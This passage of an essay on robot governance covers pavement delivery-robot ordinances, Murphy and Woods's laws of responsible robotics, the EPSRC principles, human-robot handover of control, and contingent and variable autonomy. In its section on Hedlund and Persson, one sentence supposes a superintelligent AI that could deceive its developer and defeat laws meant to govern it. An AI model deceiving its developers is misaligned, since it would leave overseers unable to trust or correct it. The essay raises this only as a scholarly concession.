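Her criticism matters for norms about who deserves respect or attention, but many norms on a pavement are harmless conventions, such as keeping to one side or joining the end of a queue. A robot can reasonably copy these if it also has a few constraints that local custom cannot override. "Never wait on a kerb ramp" is a good candidate. Engineers can check it against a map, and it protects people whom a majority might overlook, since most pedestrians can easily step over a kerb. Disabled activists had to protest against the lack of such ramps in the 1960s and 1970s. In this case the objection from social context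 supports a fixed rule, because the robot would otherwise learn from people who don't need the ramp.

### Written limits for pavements

Lawmakers have mostly responded with written rules. By 2021 ten American states and the District of Columbia had passed laws explicitly allowing pavement robots, a Starship executive told Axios. Some local governments have since tried to specify how the machines should behave. The most detailed recent attempt was a draft ordinance in Miami-Dade County, Florida, which Infobae's *Miami-Dade busca regular los robots de reparto con límites de velocidad* (2026) describes. Its main rules for the robots were these:

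- They could travel at up to 8 miles an hour on ordinary pavements, 6 in busy pedestrian areas and 10 on crossings.
- They had to stop completely before entering a crossing and give pedestrians priority at all times.
- They could not stand still for more than 30 minutes, except during a delivery or in a designated waiting area.
- They could not block crossings, wheelchair ramps, fire hydrants or bus stops.
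- They could not operate during the hours when school-zone speed limits applied.

The ban on blocking ramps addresses what happened to Ackerman. But a robot must also stop before a crossing, and it can obey both rules only if it has the ramp's correct location, which Starship's map had wrong. The other provisions would have helped less in the cases above. Coco's robot, which broke the bus shelter, had a top speed below the strictest of the draft's limits. Serve's robot was already trying to give Chaney priority. 8 miles an hour is about 3.6 metres a second, more than twice the walking speed that factory engineers assume.

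The draft also placed duties on operators, which might have achieved more. Companies would have needed an annual permit, a contact available at all hours and real-time supervision of their robots, and would have had to report any injury or damage within 24 hours. Violations would have carried fines of up to $500. Enforcement would have required two inspectors and a clerk, at an estimated $251,773 a year. Miami Today's *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026) reported in December that the plan had failed because it would cost more than it raised in fees, which the county's code forbids. Florida law still requires operators to carry $100,000 of insurance.

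Glendale, California, chose an arrangement that is easier to revise. In September 2026 its council approved a one-year pilot for two companies with 30 robots each, according to Butcher's *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*. Each company must first sign an agreement that sets the rules for its robots and allows cancellation at 30 days' notice, even if the company has done nothing wrong. This lets officials respond to problems they did not foresee, though only after the problems occur.

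San Mateo County, also in California, relies more on people who are present. Its ordinance, in force since 29 October 2026, covers mobile robots in businesses that serve the public in the county's unincorporated areas. According to National Law Review's *The Future Is Here!*, a business needs a permit for each robot and each location, and must document that pathways stay accessible and keep a public log of complaints. It must immediately stop using any robot it has reason to believe has harmed someone. A trained supervisor must be on the premises whenever a robot is working among customers, so that someone can move it if it blocks an aisle.

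## Responsible people, roles and the handover of control

The supervisor San Mateo requires can drag a robot out of an aisle without knowing which rule it was following. In 2009, two American engineers had already proposed building robot safety around people with such duties. Robin Murphy, a specialist in rescue robots at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, an expert on automation safety at Ohio State University, wrote three laws to replace Asimov's.

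In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), Murphy recalls a researcher who told the press that his team's robot obeyed the First Law because it avoided people. The robot actually avoided all sources of heat, including people. Murphy's fieldwork had convinced her that rescue robots failed mainly because their designers misunderstood how people would work with them. She drafted the new laws one Saturday morning and kept to three to mirror Asimov's. She agreed with Woods that anyone who really wanted laws would do better to start again, so the set is mainly an argument about where responsibility belongs.

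Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) prints both sets, which run roughly as follows.

| | Asimov | Murphy and Woods |
|---|---|---|
| First Law | A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm. | People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. |
| Second Law | A robot must obey human beings, subject to the First Law. | A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles. |
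| Third Law | A robot must protect itself, subject to the first two laws. | A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly and in keeping with the first two laws. |

### Functional and operational morality

Murphy and Woods took two terms from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines*. Functional morality is a robot's own capacity to make moral decisions, which it would need to follow Asimov's laws. Operational morality connects what a robot does to the choices of the people who invented, made, bought, deployed and handled it.

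Suppose a robot linen trolley hits a patient. An investigator thinking in terms of functional morality asks whether the trolley judged the situation well, while one thinking in terms of operational morality asks who chose its stopping distance, who sent it out during visiting hours and who put off cleaning its scanner.

Murphy and Woods prefer the second approach because a robot can't be held accountable in the way a person can. People make decisions knowing that others may ask them to explain, and that they will face consequences if the explanation is poor. A robot can supply a log of what it did, but it has no reputation or job to lose, and the law treats it as a product. After an accident, the people affected look for whoever set the machine up wrongly or failed to stop it.

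After an accident, people may blame the wrong person. Murphy and Woods observe that organisations still commonly blame accidents on human error when a machine was running by itself. Operational morality is meant to extend responsibility beyond the last person to touch the controls, to the people who decided how much that person would have to do and with what equipment.

Under Murphy and Woods's laws, people can still program a robot with fixed rules. A hospital might meet its responsibilities by installing a speed limit and a rule about fire doors. They object to treating the robot as the party responsible for safety, a narrower complaint than the title of their laws suggests.

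### The duty before deployment

Murphy and Woods's first law applies to the "human-robot work system", so deploying a well-built robot with an exhausted operator can break it. They thought makers of medical robots took such duties seriously, for instance by testing how hard a robotic scalpel presses and analysing how each part might fail. Researchers who built mobile robots had a worse record. In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon University set out to cross the United States in a car that steered itself, but did not get all the permissions it needed and ran into trouble in Kansas. Murphy and Woods believed some research groups had come to prefer asking forgiveness to asking permission.

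Under the proposal, developers would write a safety plan, prepare emergency checklists and fit each robot with a recorder, much like the "black box" that the European Parliament later proposed. As a test, a developer could imagine what a panel of professional engineers would write about the robot after an accident.

Unpredictability was judged a poor excuse for failing to plan. For example, nobody can predict when a robot will lose its radio signal, but everybody knows that it eventually will. Developers should therefore decide in advance what the robot does then, such as returning to base, or stopping if it loses its satellite position. In 2009, buyers could not yet count on robots having either behaviour.

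A default response to a lost signal is a good answer to the complaint that rule-writers can't foresee everything, because it covers many causes that nobody has listed. The default still has to suit the place. Stopping is sensible for a trolley in a wide corridor, but a delivery robot that stops halfway across a road makes matters worse. The person who deploys the robot knows about the road and the programmer may not, which is a reason to put the duty on both.

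### Five principles for designers, builders and users

A British group went further in directing rules at people. In September 2010 two research councils, the EPSRC for engineering and the AHRC for the humanities, brought together specialists in technology, industry, law, the arts and social science. The group put five principles online in 2011, and they appeared in a journal as *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017). The fourteen authors included Alan Winfield, who later built the robots that intercepted others heading for holes, and Tom Sorell, the philosopher who defended the older woman's steep walk.

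In brief, the principles are these:

1. Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply, "as far as is practicable", with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should use processes that assure safety and security.
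4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The councils had not asked for a document. *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016) reports that the academics wanted something to show for their time and spent much of the last day writing. Officials worried that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and they wanted to calm fears in the media. The participants insisted on stating that robots are not responsible parties in law and that users should not be deceived about what robots can do. None of the co-authors Bryson spoke to was entirely happy with the result.

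Bryson explains that the first three principles correct Asimov's laws one by one. A robot cannot be guilty of killing, so people should not build robots for killing. Describing a robot as obeying orders already treats it as a moral agent, so the second principle says that people should make it conform to the law like any other technology. A robot has no self to protect, so the third principle protects people from badly made robots. The group wanted the first principle to be absolute, but armies already used robots as weapons, and the group feared that the whole list would lose its influence if it opened with a rule everyone knew to be false.

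The commentaries on the principles are often more useful than the principles themselves. For the second principle, Boden and colleagues consider a care robot that watches a vulnerable person day and night and sends the data to a hospital. Its designers must balance the medical benefit against the person's privacy and right to refuse treatment, limit how long anyone keeps the data, and perhaps provide an off-switch. For the third, they deleted a phrase that would have let owners equip robots to defend themselves against thieves and vandals. For the fifth, they suggest a register like Britain's register of car keepers. It might cover only robots that roam outdoors or work in places like schools and hospitals.

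Boden and colleagues called the list a living document meant to inform debate. Bryson accepts that people need some way to update it, but she thinks policy should be hard to change, because its purpose is to stop people dithering. These views can be reconciled if experts revise the list every few years, after consultation, and companies building robots in the meantime treat the current version as settled. A defence of fixed rules requires only that they stay settled between revisions.

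The first attempt to revise the principles came at a workshop in Sheffield in April 2016. Prescott and Szollosy (2017), in *Ethical principles of robotics*, report that participants voted on fourteen proposed changes and adopted nine. They also agreed unanimously that the principles needed amending through a thorough and inclusive process. By then the principles had influenced a British standard, BS 8611, which lists deception and the tendency to treat robots as human among its ethical hazards. In another post that spring, Bryson (2016) admitted having been unsure whether a web page agreed by a group of experts counted as policy, and gave Winfield much of the credit for making it policy.

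### Law, ethics and "just tools"

The five principles don't make clear which of them the law already enforces, and Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, considers this their main fault. A manufacturer may think it can choose whether to follow a principle that is in fact a legal obligation with penalties. The list also leaves out most of what an ethical code could usefully add, which is conduct the law doesn't yet require.

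Müller is particularly puzzled by the phrase "as far as is practicable", since nobody can normally promise to obey the law only when it is convenient. In British health and safety law, the similar phrase "reasonably practicable" sets the extent of many of an employer's duties. The wording in the second principle seems instead to qualify obedience to law in general, and Müller is right that the authors should have explained or removed it.

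He also objects that the fifth principle refers to "the person" with legal responsibility, because the user, the seller and the manufacturer can all be responsible at the same time, and the manufacturer is usually a company. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but Boden and colleagues had said in their commentary that a designer and a user might share the blame for a malfunction. They saw the register as a way for someone who has been hurt to find somebody to approach. A court or an insurer could then work out who was at fault. Müller suspects that existing liability law can handle most robots, because earlier products have also caused harm without an obvious culprit.

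Tony Prescott, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who chaired the workshop, raised a different objection to the principles. He noticed that they first describe robots as multi-use tools, which is true of most, but then as "just tools", which rules out their being anything else. *Robots are not just tools* (Prescott, 2017) separates what robots are from how people see them. Robots might be mere tools or might have significant psychological capacities, and in either case people might or might not see them as tools. Of these four combinations, he thinks the principles deal only with the one in which robots are tools and people will see them that way unless a designer deceives them.

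The most important possibility for present robots is that people may treat a machine as more than a tool even when they know what it is. In a 1944 experiment, viewers of a film described moving geometric shapes as if they were characters with motives. Owners of Sony's robot dogs have mourned them. If Prescott is right, labelling a robot as a machine will not stop a lonely person from becoming attached to it, and transparency will protect people less than the fourth principle implies. Prescott discloses that he is a director of a company that develops companion robots, but the evidence about moving shapes doesn't depend on that.

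Bryson replies that a robot is an artefact by definition, because people decide how to make it. She thinks researchers could test the claim that companion robots need deception to work. She doubts the claim, because people become attached to fictional characters without being fooled.

The dispute over whether robots are tools or companions matters less to responsibility than either side implies. The case for holding people responsible for robots rests on their power to design, supervise and withdraw them, and it would still hold if some robots turned out to be companions as well as tools. A dog is not a tool, for example, but its owner may still have to pay for the damage it does.

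### Asimov's laws as duties of developers

When Hedlund and Persson rewrote Asimov's laws for developers, they had to repair the Third Law as well as the Second, because it is unclear whether a program that keeps learning should protect the version its developer released or the version it has since become. They made the developer responsible for ensuring that the algorithm protects itself "as it was intended by the developer", with limits on how far it may adapt.

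Hedlund and Persson tested the revised laws on recommender algorithms. They assumed that these algorithms damage democracy by showing different people different pictures of the world, and that damage to democracy harms humanity. The Zeroth Law would then require the developer to give everyone who makes the same search the same results. Some individuals would be worse off without personalised recommendations, but the First Law, which protects individuals, ranks below the Zeroth. They conclude that the revised laws work fairly well for a case like this.

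The ranking settled the conflict only after Hedlund and Persson had assumed that personal recommendations harm humanity, which a company would dispute. Both repairs also depend on the developer's intentions, because Hedlund and Persson define authorised users as people who use the algorithm as intended. A developer who intended to keep people scrolling all night could satisfy the repaired Second and Third Laws. Only the laws about harm could prohibit this, and they are still as vague as when they applied to robots.

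People usually hold someone responsible for what she could control, but a developer can't predict everything a learning system will do. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when harm occurs and nobody had enough control to answer for it. Hedlund and Persson draw on writers who would instead base responsibility on supervision, as with the parent of a small child. The developer trains, maintains and improves the system, so she can be responsible for its behaviour without foreseeing each step.

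The comparison with a parent fits a company that runs its own delivery robots and can watch them and call them in. It fits less well when a firm sold a household robot years ago and the owner has since taught it new habits, because a parent is normally around when a child learns something new and the firm is not. Hedlund and Persson also concede that their laws would probably fail for an imagined superintelligent AI that was conscious, and might fail for one that only behaved as if it understood, because it could deceive its developer.

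Duties for people are often as loosely worded as rules for robots. Murphy and Woods demand the "highest" standards, but there may be no obvious standard for a robot on a pavement, because the industrial one excludes service robots in public places. The British principles don't clearly define a robot, and *Reflections on the EPSRC principles of robotics from the new far side of the law* traces many of their other difficulties to this weakness. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, adds that what counts as safe depends on how people describe the robot's task. That task may be hard to define when the robot does one part of a job that several people share.

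This vagueness does less damage than it would in a robot's own instructions, because a hospital unsure whether its trolleys meet the standard has time to ask a regulator or run a trial at night. The greater danger is that nobody will enforce the duty. Miami-Dade's plan for pavement robots failed because of the cost of enforcement.

### Whom a robot should answer

Murphy and Woods set out to put responsibility on people, but their second and third laws both begin with what a robot must do. Although someone will have to design that behaviour, the robot will have to carry it out with a particular person, so some of the difficulty with fixed rules remains.

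Murphy and Woods define responsiveness as the ability to react to people in ways that fit their roles. Asimov's Second Law requires robots to take orders from every human being. They think a robot should be free to ignore a hacker completely, to ask someone who exceeds her authority to get a superior's confirmation, and to warn a person who interferes with a police robot. A robot may also need to respond to people who have given no order. In a hospital corridor, it can keep visitors safe by not hitting them, but it might also say "excuse me" or turn its camera towards them to show that it has detected them. The right signal depends on the people involved, because a trained team may coordinate by gesture and position, while a stranger needs plain speech.

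In a hospital, much of this could be set out in a table of permissions. A nurse may send the linen trolley to a ward, a technician may open its software, and a visitor may only make it move aside. The trolley could use staff badges to distinguish them in most cases. These are fixed rules, and they would be much better than having the trolley obey everybody.

Roles are harder to assign on public streets. Emily Ackerman had no role in Starship's operation when its robot blocked the kerb ramp in Pittsburgh, but nobody had a better claim to make it move. A designer who thought of roles only as ranks in an organisation would have given her no say. The table of roles needs an entry for anyone the robot is blocking, and the robot needs some means of receiving their request to move.

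Robotaxis have had trouble responding to people with authority over traffic, a role that every human driver recognises. In November 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled its cars for a software update because of problems with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where a person directs the traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, explains that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the posted rules and follow an officer. One car had tried to drive past a rolling roadblock, in which police vehicles slow all the traffic behind them. California had banned the company's cars from its freeways earlier that month, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide.

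The rule that a police officer's instruction overrides a traffic light is short, old and fixed, and human drivers learn it for their test. The hard part is recognising the officer and understanding the gesture. A car that obeys anyone in a bright vest would let a prankster stop traffic, but one that requires too much proof will drive into an emergency. Waymo's trouble therefore supports Murphy and Woods on the importance of roles, but it is no reason to think that a written rule about roles is the wrong approach.

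### A robot at a ledge

Murphy and Woods's third law concerns the transfer of control over a robot's actions, either between the robot and a person or between people. They complained that remote operators had to make every decision for bomb-disposal and military robots, and compared this to making an astronaut ask mission control for permission to duck. They said these operators worked with a time delay, a poor display and often too little sleep.

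Engineers had known of a partial remedy, called guarded motion, since the 1960s. A person drives the robot, but software blocks any move that would cause a collision or break a speed limit unless the driver explicitly insists. Murphy and Woods call the wider ability situated autonomy, meaning that the robot has enough independence to deal with its current conditions. In 2009 a cheap robotic vacuum cleaner could detect a staircase and avoid falling, while many far more expensive robots could not.

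In Ohio State University's announcement, Woods gave the example of a robot that should not drive off a ledge unless a human needs it to. The robot must be able to protect itself, but also to hand control of that protection to the right person at the right time.

Some invented numbers show how the handover might work. A rescue robot is crossing a damaged building at *v* = 0.5 metres a second when its sensors detect a drop *d* = 2 metres ahead. It needs *b* = 0.25 metres to stop. If it keeps moving and asks its operator what to do, she has

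(*d* − *b*) / *v* = (2 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 3.5 seconds

before the robot can no longer avoid the edge. She has been watching another robot's camera and needs 8 seconds to make sense of this one. A request made on the move would come 4.5 seconds too late, so the robot should proceed differently:

1. It stops by itself, well short of the edge.
2. It alerts the operator assigned to it and shows her the drop, its own position and the reason it stopped.
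3. It stays still until she confirms that she has control, so that neither of them assumes the other is driving.
4. She decides. If someone lies injured below and the robot carries a radio or water, she may order it over the edge and accept its loss.
5. When she hands control back, the robot confirms before it moves.

If the radio fails before she answers, the robot stays where it is or follows its default for a lost signal. Under the law about roles, an onlooker who shouts at the robot to jump has no authority over it.

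The whole procedure depends on the robot stopping first, which removes the deadline. If the floor were giving way, the robot would have to retreat without asking. Murphy and Woods also accept that control should sometimes stay with the machine. Some aircraft software rejects a pilot's command that would push the plane beyond its safe limits when there is no time to discuss it. Who should be in charge therefore depends on the situation, and other researchers have developed this idea into a view of autonomy.

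The law requiring a smooth transfer of control barely specifies how smooth the transfer must be. Murphy and Woods wanted designers to identify in advance the kinds of situation that call for a transfer and to make the handover part of each person's role. Engineers could then rehearse and time the handover.

### When the person is not ready

Research on drivers gives the best idea of how handovers go wrong, because a car at speed can't always stop and wait for a person to respond. In cars that drive themselves under some conditions, the human becomes a supervisor. According to *When Context Dominates* (2026), the driver must regain awareness of the situation, interpret the car's request and take hold of the controls before a takeover can succeed.

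Researchers measure takeover time in different ways. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of the field, found that the interval called takeover time in one study was called reaction time in another. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. A driver can deliberately turn the wheel before she has noticed the lorry beside her, so even under this sensible definition, a short takeover time is weak evidence of a good takeover.

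The warnings that researchers test are brief. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), 37 people in a driving simulator were warned 4, 8 or 12 seconds before the car stopped driving itself, and were shown a countdown. They took over by pressing a button on the steering wheel. At 30 metres a second, a fast motorway speed, a car covers 120, 240 or 360 metres in those times. The participants had begun a distracting task only about a minute before the warning. A real driver may not have driven for an hour, so success in this test would not prove that 12 seconds is enough on the road.

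A robot can also ask for help so often that its operator can never turn to anything else. Researchers tested this with *AURA* (2026), a system in which a person and an AI model share control of a robot travelling through a city, on 29 scenarios replayed in a partial simulation. They first assumed that a person could take over instantly and give control back after a fifth of a second, then that each takeover would last one, two or three seconds. When takeovers were longer, there were fewer of them, because one takeover covered several moments when the robot would have asked again, but the person spent more time in control overall.

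This suggests that operators should keep control until a difficult stretch is over, which would also mean fewer handovers that could go badly. But the simulated operator was always ready, so the test measured how much human work the robot required, not whether a tired person would do it well.

Waymo avoids some of these problems by never letting remote staff drive the car. After its safety chief told a Senate hearing about the company's remote workers, Sims had to correct an early version of *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines*. Waymo said that the staff provide information about an unusual situation, which the car uses while staying in control. No inattentive driver has to take over suddenly, and a slow reply delays the car instead of causing a crash, as long as the car can wait somewhere safe.

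A blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 left groups of Waymo cars standing at junctions, and the company said later that a surge of requests had overwhelmed its remote assistance. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that Waymo has about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at a time. Suppose 700 cars asked for help at once and each request took two minutes. The last car would get its answer after 20 minutes. Any company that shares a few helpers among many robots can face the same problem. The average number of requests is a poor guide to staffing, because an event that makes one robot need help often affects the rest at the same time.

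The blackout also shows that the rescue robot's first step, to stop and ask, is safe only where the robot can stop out of the way and somebody will answer soon. A robot waiting on a landing endangers nobody, but a car waiting at a junction may block an ambulance.

These failures matter for deciding who should be liable when a handover comes too late. If a law simply makes the human responsible, the person held liable may be a driver who had four seconds to take over, or a remote worker with a queue of cars. Murphy and Woods's first law suggests holding the company that deploys the robots liable instead, since it covers the whole work system before deployment. The company decides how much warning a person gets, how many robots she looks after and what the robots do while they wait, so it should be liable for a handover that no alert person could have managed.

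## Contingent autonomy

The handovers that Murphy and Woods wanted are easier to plan if a robot brings a known amount of autonomy to each situation and only has to keep it or give it up. Sumartojo, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Contingent autonomy*, think of autonomy differently. They are roboticists and social scientists, most of them from Monash University in Melbourne, and they make three claims:

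- A robot's autonomy depends on its spatial context.
- It unfolds in encounters between people, robots and "other things, creatures and substances".
- People continually work out who is accountable for what the robot does, which implies that nobody can assign all of it in advance.

If these claims are true, even a carefully worded rule that sets in advance what a robot may do on its own will suit some encounters and not others.

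The claims came from a series of online workshops. Participants chose a public place, designed a robot's behaviour for it and tested the behaviour in a simulator, learning what the robot could and could not do as they went.

### The lost child

*Aligning Robot's Behaviours and Users' Perceptions Through Participatory Prototyping* (Carreno-Medrano, Tian and colleagues, 2021) describes two such workshops in detail. Five of the six people who proposed contingent autonomy also worked on this study. Its workshops may not be the ones the 2024 framework was based on, but they began in the same way and then continued with a real robot.

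Twelve Monash staff from faculties including architecture, arts and criminology took part. Most had no experience of robots or programming. They met by video call because of the pandemic and worked in two groups with Pepper, a humanoid robot common in public places. Each participant had a list of everything Pepper could do, and each group had a technical expert to help. Participants built behaviours by joining blocks on a screen, each standing for something the robot could do or perceive, and watched a simulated Pepper carry out the behaviours.

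One group put Pepper in a shopping mall, where it greeted people, reminded them to keep their distance and danced when it was idle. The other group chose a tourist attraction, where the robot cleaned the floor, gave directions and took photographs. Both groups also happened to design a routine for helping a lost child.

A month later, eleven of the twelve returned and tried this routine on a real Pepper, watching over a live video feed while a researcher played the child. Pepper seemed to run through its script whatever the "child" said or did, and participants found its movements abrupt and intrusive. They noticed that Pepper had no uniform to show a child that it was safe to talk to. One wondered whether some of its actions would disturb a child with autism.

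The mall group decided that no robot should deal with a lost child. They had Pepper direct lost adults instead, and made it wait until somebody approached. The other group kept the routine but added pauses, made Pepper announce its next action, and tried to improve its decisions.

Whether Pepper can look after a lost child by itself depends on where it is. In a mall with a staffed information desk, it might only have to call someone over. At a tourist site that is about to close, the same script could leave the child alone with the robot. In a noisy hall, its speech recognition might not catch her name.

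Other people affect the outcome too. The child may cry or run away, and a passing adult may take over or may assume that the robot is handling the situation and walk on. What people believe about a robot can change how they treat it. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) cites an experiment in which participants were less likely to swerve to avoid a collision with an autonomous robot than with one under remote control. Objects can also affect the outcome. A uniform, for example, might have made the child more willing to talk.

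Participants also asked how much responsibility the robot and the person dealing with it should each bear if something went wrong. A lost child can hardly bear any, and a robot cannot be held accountable, so the responsibility has to fall on adults such as the mall's managers or whoever wrote the script. The mall group left the decision about the child to a person. They did so only after watching the robot perform badly, which fits the claim that people work out accountability as they go along.

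But they agreed that Pepper should not deal with lost children or approach anyone. An open-ended process had produced clear, sensible fixed rules, so the workshop supports revising rules more than it supports doing without them.

### From the simulator to the room

In the simulator, both groups had thought Pepper could look after a lost child. Their most serious doubts emerged when they saw the physical robot try, so a study that used only the simulator would probably have missed these doubts.

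Participants rated Pepper before and after the second workshop. Their ratings of trust, reliability and expected success fell, while any changes in likeability and perceived intelligence were not statistically significant. Only eleven people gave ratings, but Carreno-Medrano and colleagues used a test that depends on whether each person's rating rose or fell, not by how much. If nobody gave the same score twice, at least ten of the eleven must have lowered their rating for a fall to be significant.

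The researchers also sorted the reasons participants gave for their opinions and changes. About half concerned the complexity of the setting, 24% the gap between what the robot did and what people wanted from it, and 15% the risks. Only about 11% concerned faults and limitations in the robot or the software. This suggests that a more reliable Pepper would have removed few of the objections, although the technical experts who did the sorting had helped design the behaviours.

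It is less clear that the physical robot caused the fall in trust. No comparison group spent the second workshop in the simulator, and another hour of programming might have lowered expectations anyway. The participants never shared a room with Pepper, and an adult colleague of the researchers played the child. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues hoped to hold later workshops in person.

Sumartojo and colleagues use simulator workshops to study how people come to understand robots. The workshops are good evidence of that, but weak evidence of what happens among strangers in a mall, because a simulator contains only what somebody put there. Some later projects get closer to real places. *Robots in the Wild* (2024) describes a city walk with a picture of a robot, like the one Yu and colleagues held in Wellington. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) reports four workshops in which people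 with mobility disabilities and robot practitioners were paired to work through cards describing encounters, such as a robot bumping into someone's mobility aid. These participants know pavements in a way that a simulator's programmers may not, but neither method puts a moving robot among passers-by.

### Switching between levels

Engineers have their own way of making autonomy depend on circumstances, called variable autonomy. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 42 papers on it and defines it as a way for people and robots to work together in which the robot's level of autonomy changes during operation as the context changes.

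The idea of levels of autonomy goes back to a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who listed ten, with less need for human intervention at each step. The scale for cars, from 0 (the driver does everything) to 5 (the car drives itself anywhere), descends from theirs. Designers usually chose a robot's level before it went into service. With variable autonomy, an operator might drive a rescue robot while the radio link is good, and the robot would navigate by itself when the link fails. The designers of such a robot have to decide who can start a change in autonomy, which abilities it affects, what triggers it, and whether to settle it before or during operation.

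*Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) describes frameworks that balance the quality of a decision against the cost of poor coordination. A much simplified rule shows how this might work. Let *q*ₕ be the probability that a person decides correctly and *q*ᵣ the probability that the robot does. Let *L* be the loss from a wrong decision, *c* the cost of each second's delay and *t* the expected wait for the person. The robot should ask for help if

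(*q*ₕ − *q*ᵣ) × *L* > *c* × *t*

Suppose Pepper has to judge whether a child standing alone is lost. A guard would be right 95% of the time and Pepper 70%. A mistake counts as a loss of 100 units, and each second of delay as a loss of 0.2. Asking the guard reduces the expected loss from mistakes by 25 units, which justifies a wait of up to 125 seconds. Pepper should therefore call the guard in a mall where he can arrive in a minute, but decide by itself at a tourist site where the nearest attendant is five minutes away.

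The same robot with the same software should therefore act more independently in one place than in the other, so a fixed rule can express at least part of the claim about spatial context. But the rule also makes Pepper act alone where nobody is near enough to correct its mistakes, unless the designer raises *L* to allow for this. And it can't account for factors nobody listed, such as the possibility that the robot's approach will frighten the child.

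Variable autonomy has produced some good results. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) presents a system that decides whether the operator or the software should control a robot, based on the operator's state and intentions and a ranking of how critical different conditions are. The robot had fewer collisions, and the operator and the software competed for control less often. A system can also learn when to change levels instead of following rules written by its designers. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* reports that such a system did better than systems with fixed levels in teams of several people and robots.

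However, Reinmund and colleagues found that researchers had mostly tested variable autonomy in artificial settings. Half of the 28 experiments in their review used virtual environments, and many of the others used contrived ones such as indoor obstacle courses. Eleven relied on students from the researchers' own universities. The experiments largely lacked the changing, complicated surroundings that are supposed to justify variable autonomy, so the evidence for it has much the same weakness as the evidence from the simulator workshops.

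### Six meanings of autonomy

A single scale of levels also hides differences between kinds of autonomy. Kim and colleagues reviewed 500 papers on human-robot interaction and found that 238 used "autonomous" only as a label. Another 235 defined the word or implied a definition, and about three-quarters of these meant that the robot worked without a human operator. The review also cites one study in which people trusted a more autonomous robot more, and another in which they trusted it less. Kim and colleagues think both findings can be right, because the first study apparently measured how little people intervened and the second how capable the robot's reasoning was.

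They distinguish six forms of autonomy. The ratings of Pepper's lost-child script in the last column are illustrative.

| Form | What it measures | Pepper with the lost child |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | How far the robot runs without an operator | High: nobody steers it |
| Intentional | How far it works towards a goal that it represents internally | Low: it follows steps without checking that the child is safe |
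| Shared | How far operator and robot both purposefully take part | None, unless it calls a guard |
| Non-deterministic | How far its behaviour is left open before it runs | Low: the participants scripted it |
| Cognitive | How far it reasons and makes decisions | Low: it recognises some words and faces |
| Physical | How far it can move and act | Moderate: it can gesture and move about |

Pepper would be close to fully autonomous on a scale that measured only human intervention. Participants felt it lacked flexibility and judgement, which belong to other rows of the table.

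In the taxonomy, a robot has each form of autonomy to some degree, whereas Sumartojo and colleagues would expect that degree to change with the encounter. The two views are compatible, and the taxonomy helps specify which forms of autonomy a place affects. A noisy hall reduces Pepper's cognitive autonomy and a flight of stairs reduces its physical autonomy, while its operational autonomy may stay the same. A designer will therefore learn more by filling in the table again for each new place than by only noting that autonomy is contingent.

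### The people behind an autonomous act

A robot without an operator may still depend on people nearby. For *Accomplishing Robotic Autonomy*, Xu and Hauser (2024) visited a university engineering laboratory 45 times over a year, for two to five hours each time. They followed sixteen roboticists working on a humanoid, called Dra in the paper, and on a chair-shaped robot for moving hospital patients.

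In one session the team tested new code meant to make Dra pick up a hammer-like object and put it in a box by itself. The code controlled the grasp but did not keep the robot steady, so one roboticist braced its heel with his feet. Another held the robot and worked the switch of a ceiling tether. Dra's arms had a limited range, so the team put bright tape on the floor and the table to mark where everything had to stand.

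The team also filmed Dra cooking ramen. Off camera, an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot, and colleagues opened the packets and poured the water. The shots also left out the cables and the tether. The video's title called it a teleoperation demonstration, so the team did not claim that Dra was cooking by itself, though a viewer who missed the title could easily think so. The hammer test is better evidence about autonomy because the robot was supposed to be acting alone in that test.

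Xu and Hauser conclude that autonomy is an arrangement between people and robots, not simply a technical attribute. Their evidence comes from experimental machines in one laboratory, and a finished product should need much less human support. But human work does not disappear when robots go on sale, as Waymo's remote assistants show. Designers can also find it hard to know which people will matter. The team building the chair expected it to save nurses time but had not involved any nurses in the project.

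The tape on the floor supports the claim that autonomy depends on place. The team used it to fix the positions of the robot, the table and the hammer, which made a fragile ability repeatable. If a robot is dependable only in certain surroundings, one reasonable response is to control those surroundings, as factories did with the fence. A hospital could do something similar by marking a lane for its linen trolleys and keeping it clear.

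### What a certifier could approve

Sumartojo and colleagues end by speculating about open-ended robot design that would work with contingency instead of trying to control it. This would be awkward for a safety certifier, who has to approve a robot before the public meets it. Kim and colleagues say it is unclear how to measure how much of a robot's behaviour is left open beforehand. An engineer could count the "if" statements in the robot's program, or the kinds of place where the robot might operate, but a certifier would learn little from either count about how it would treat a child.

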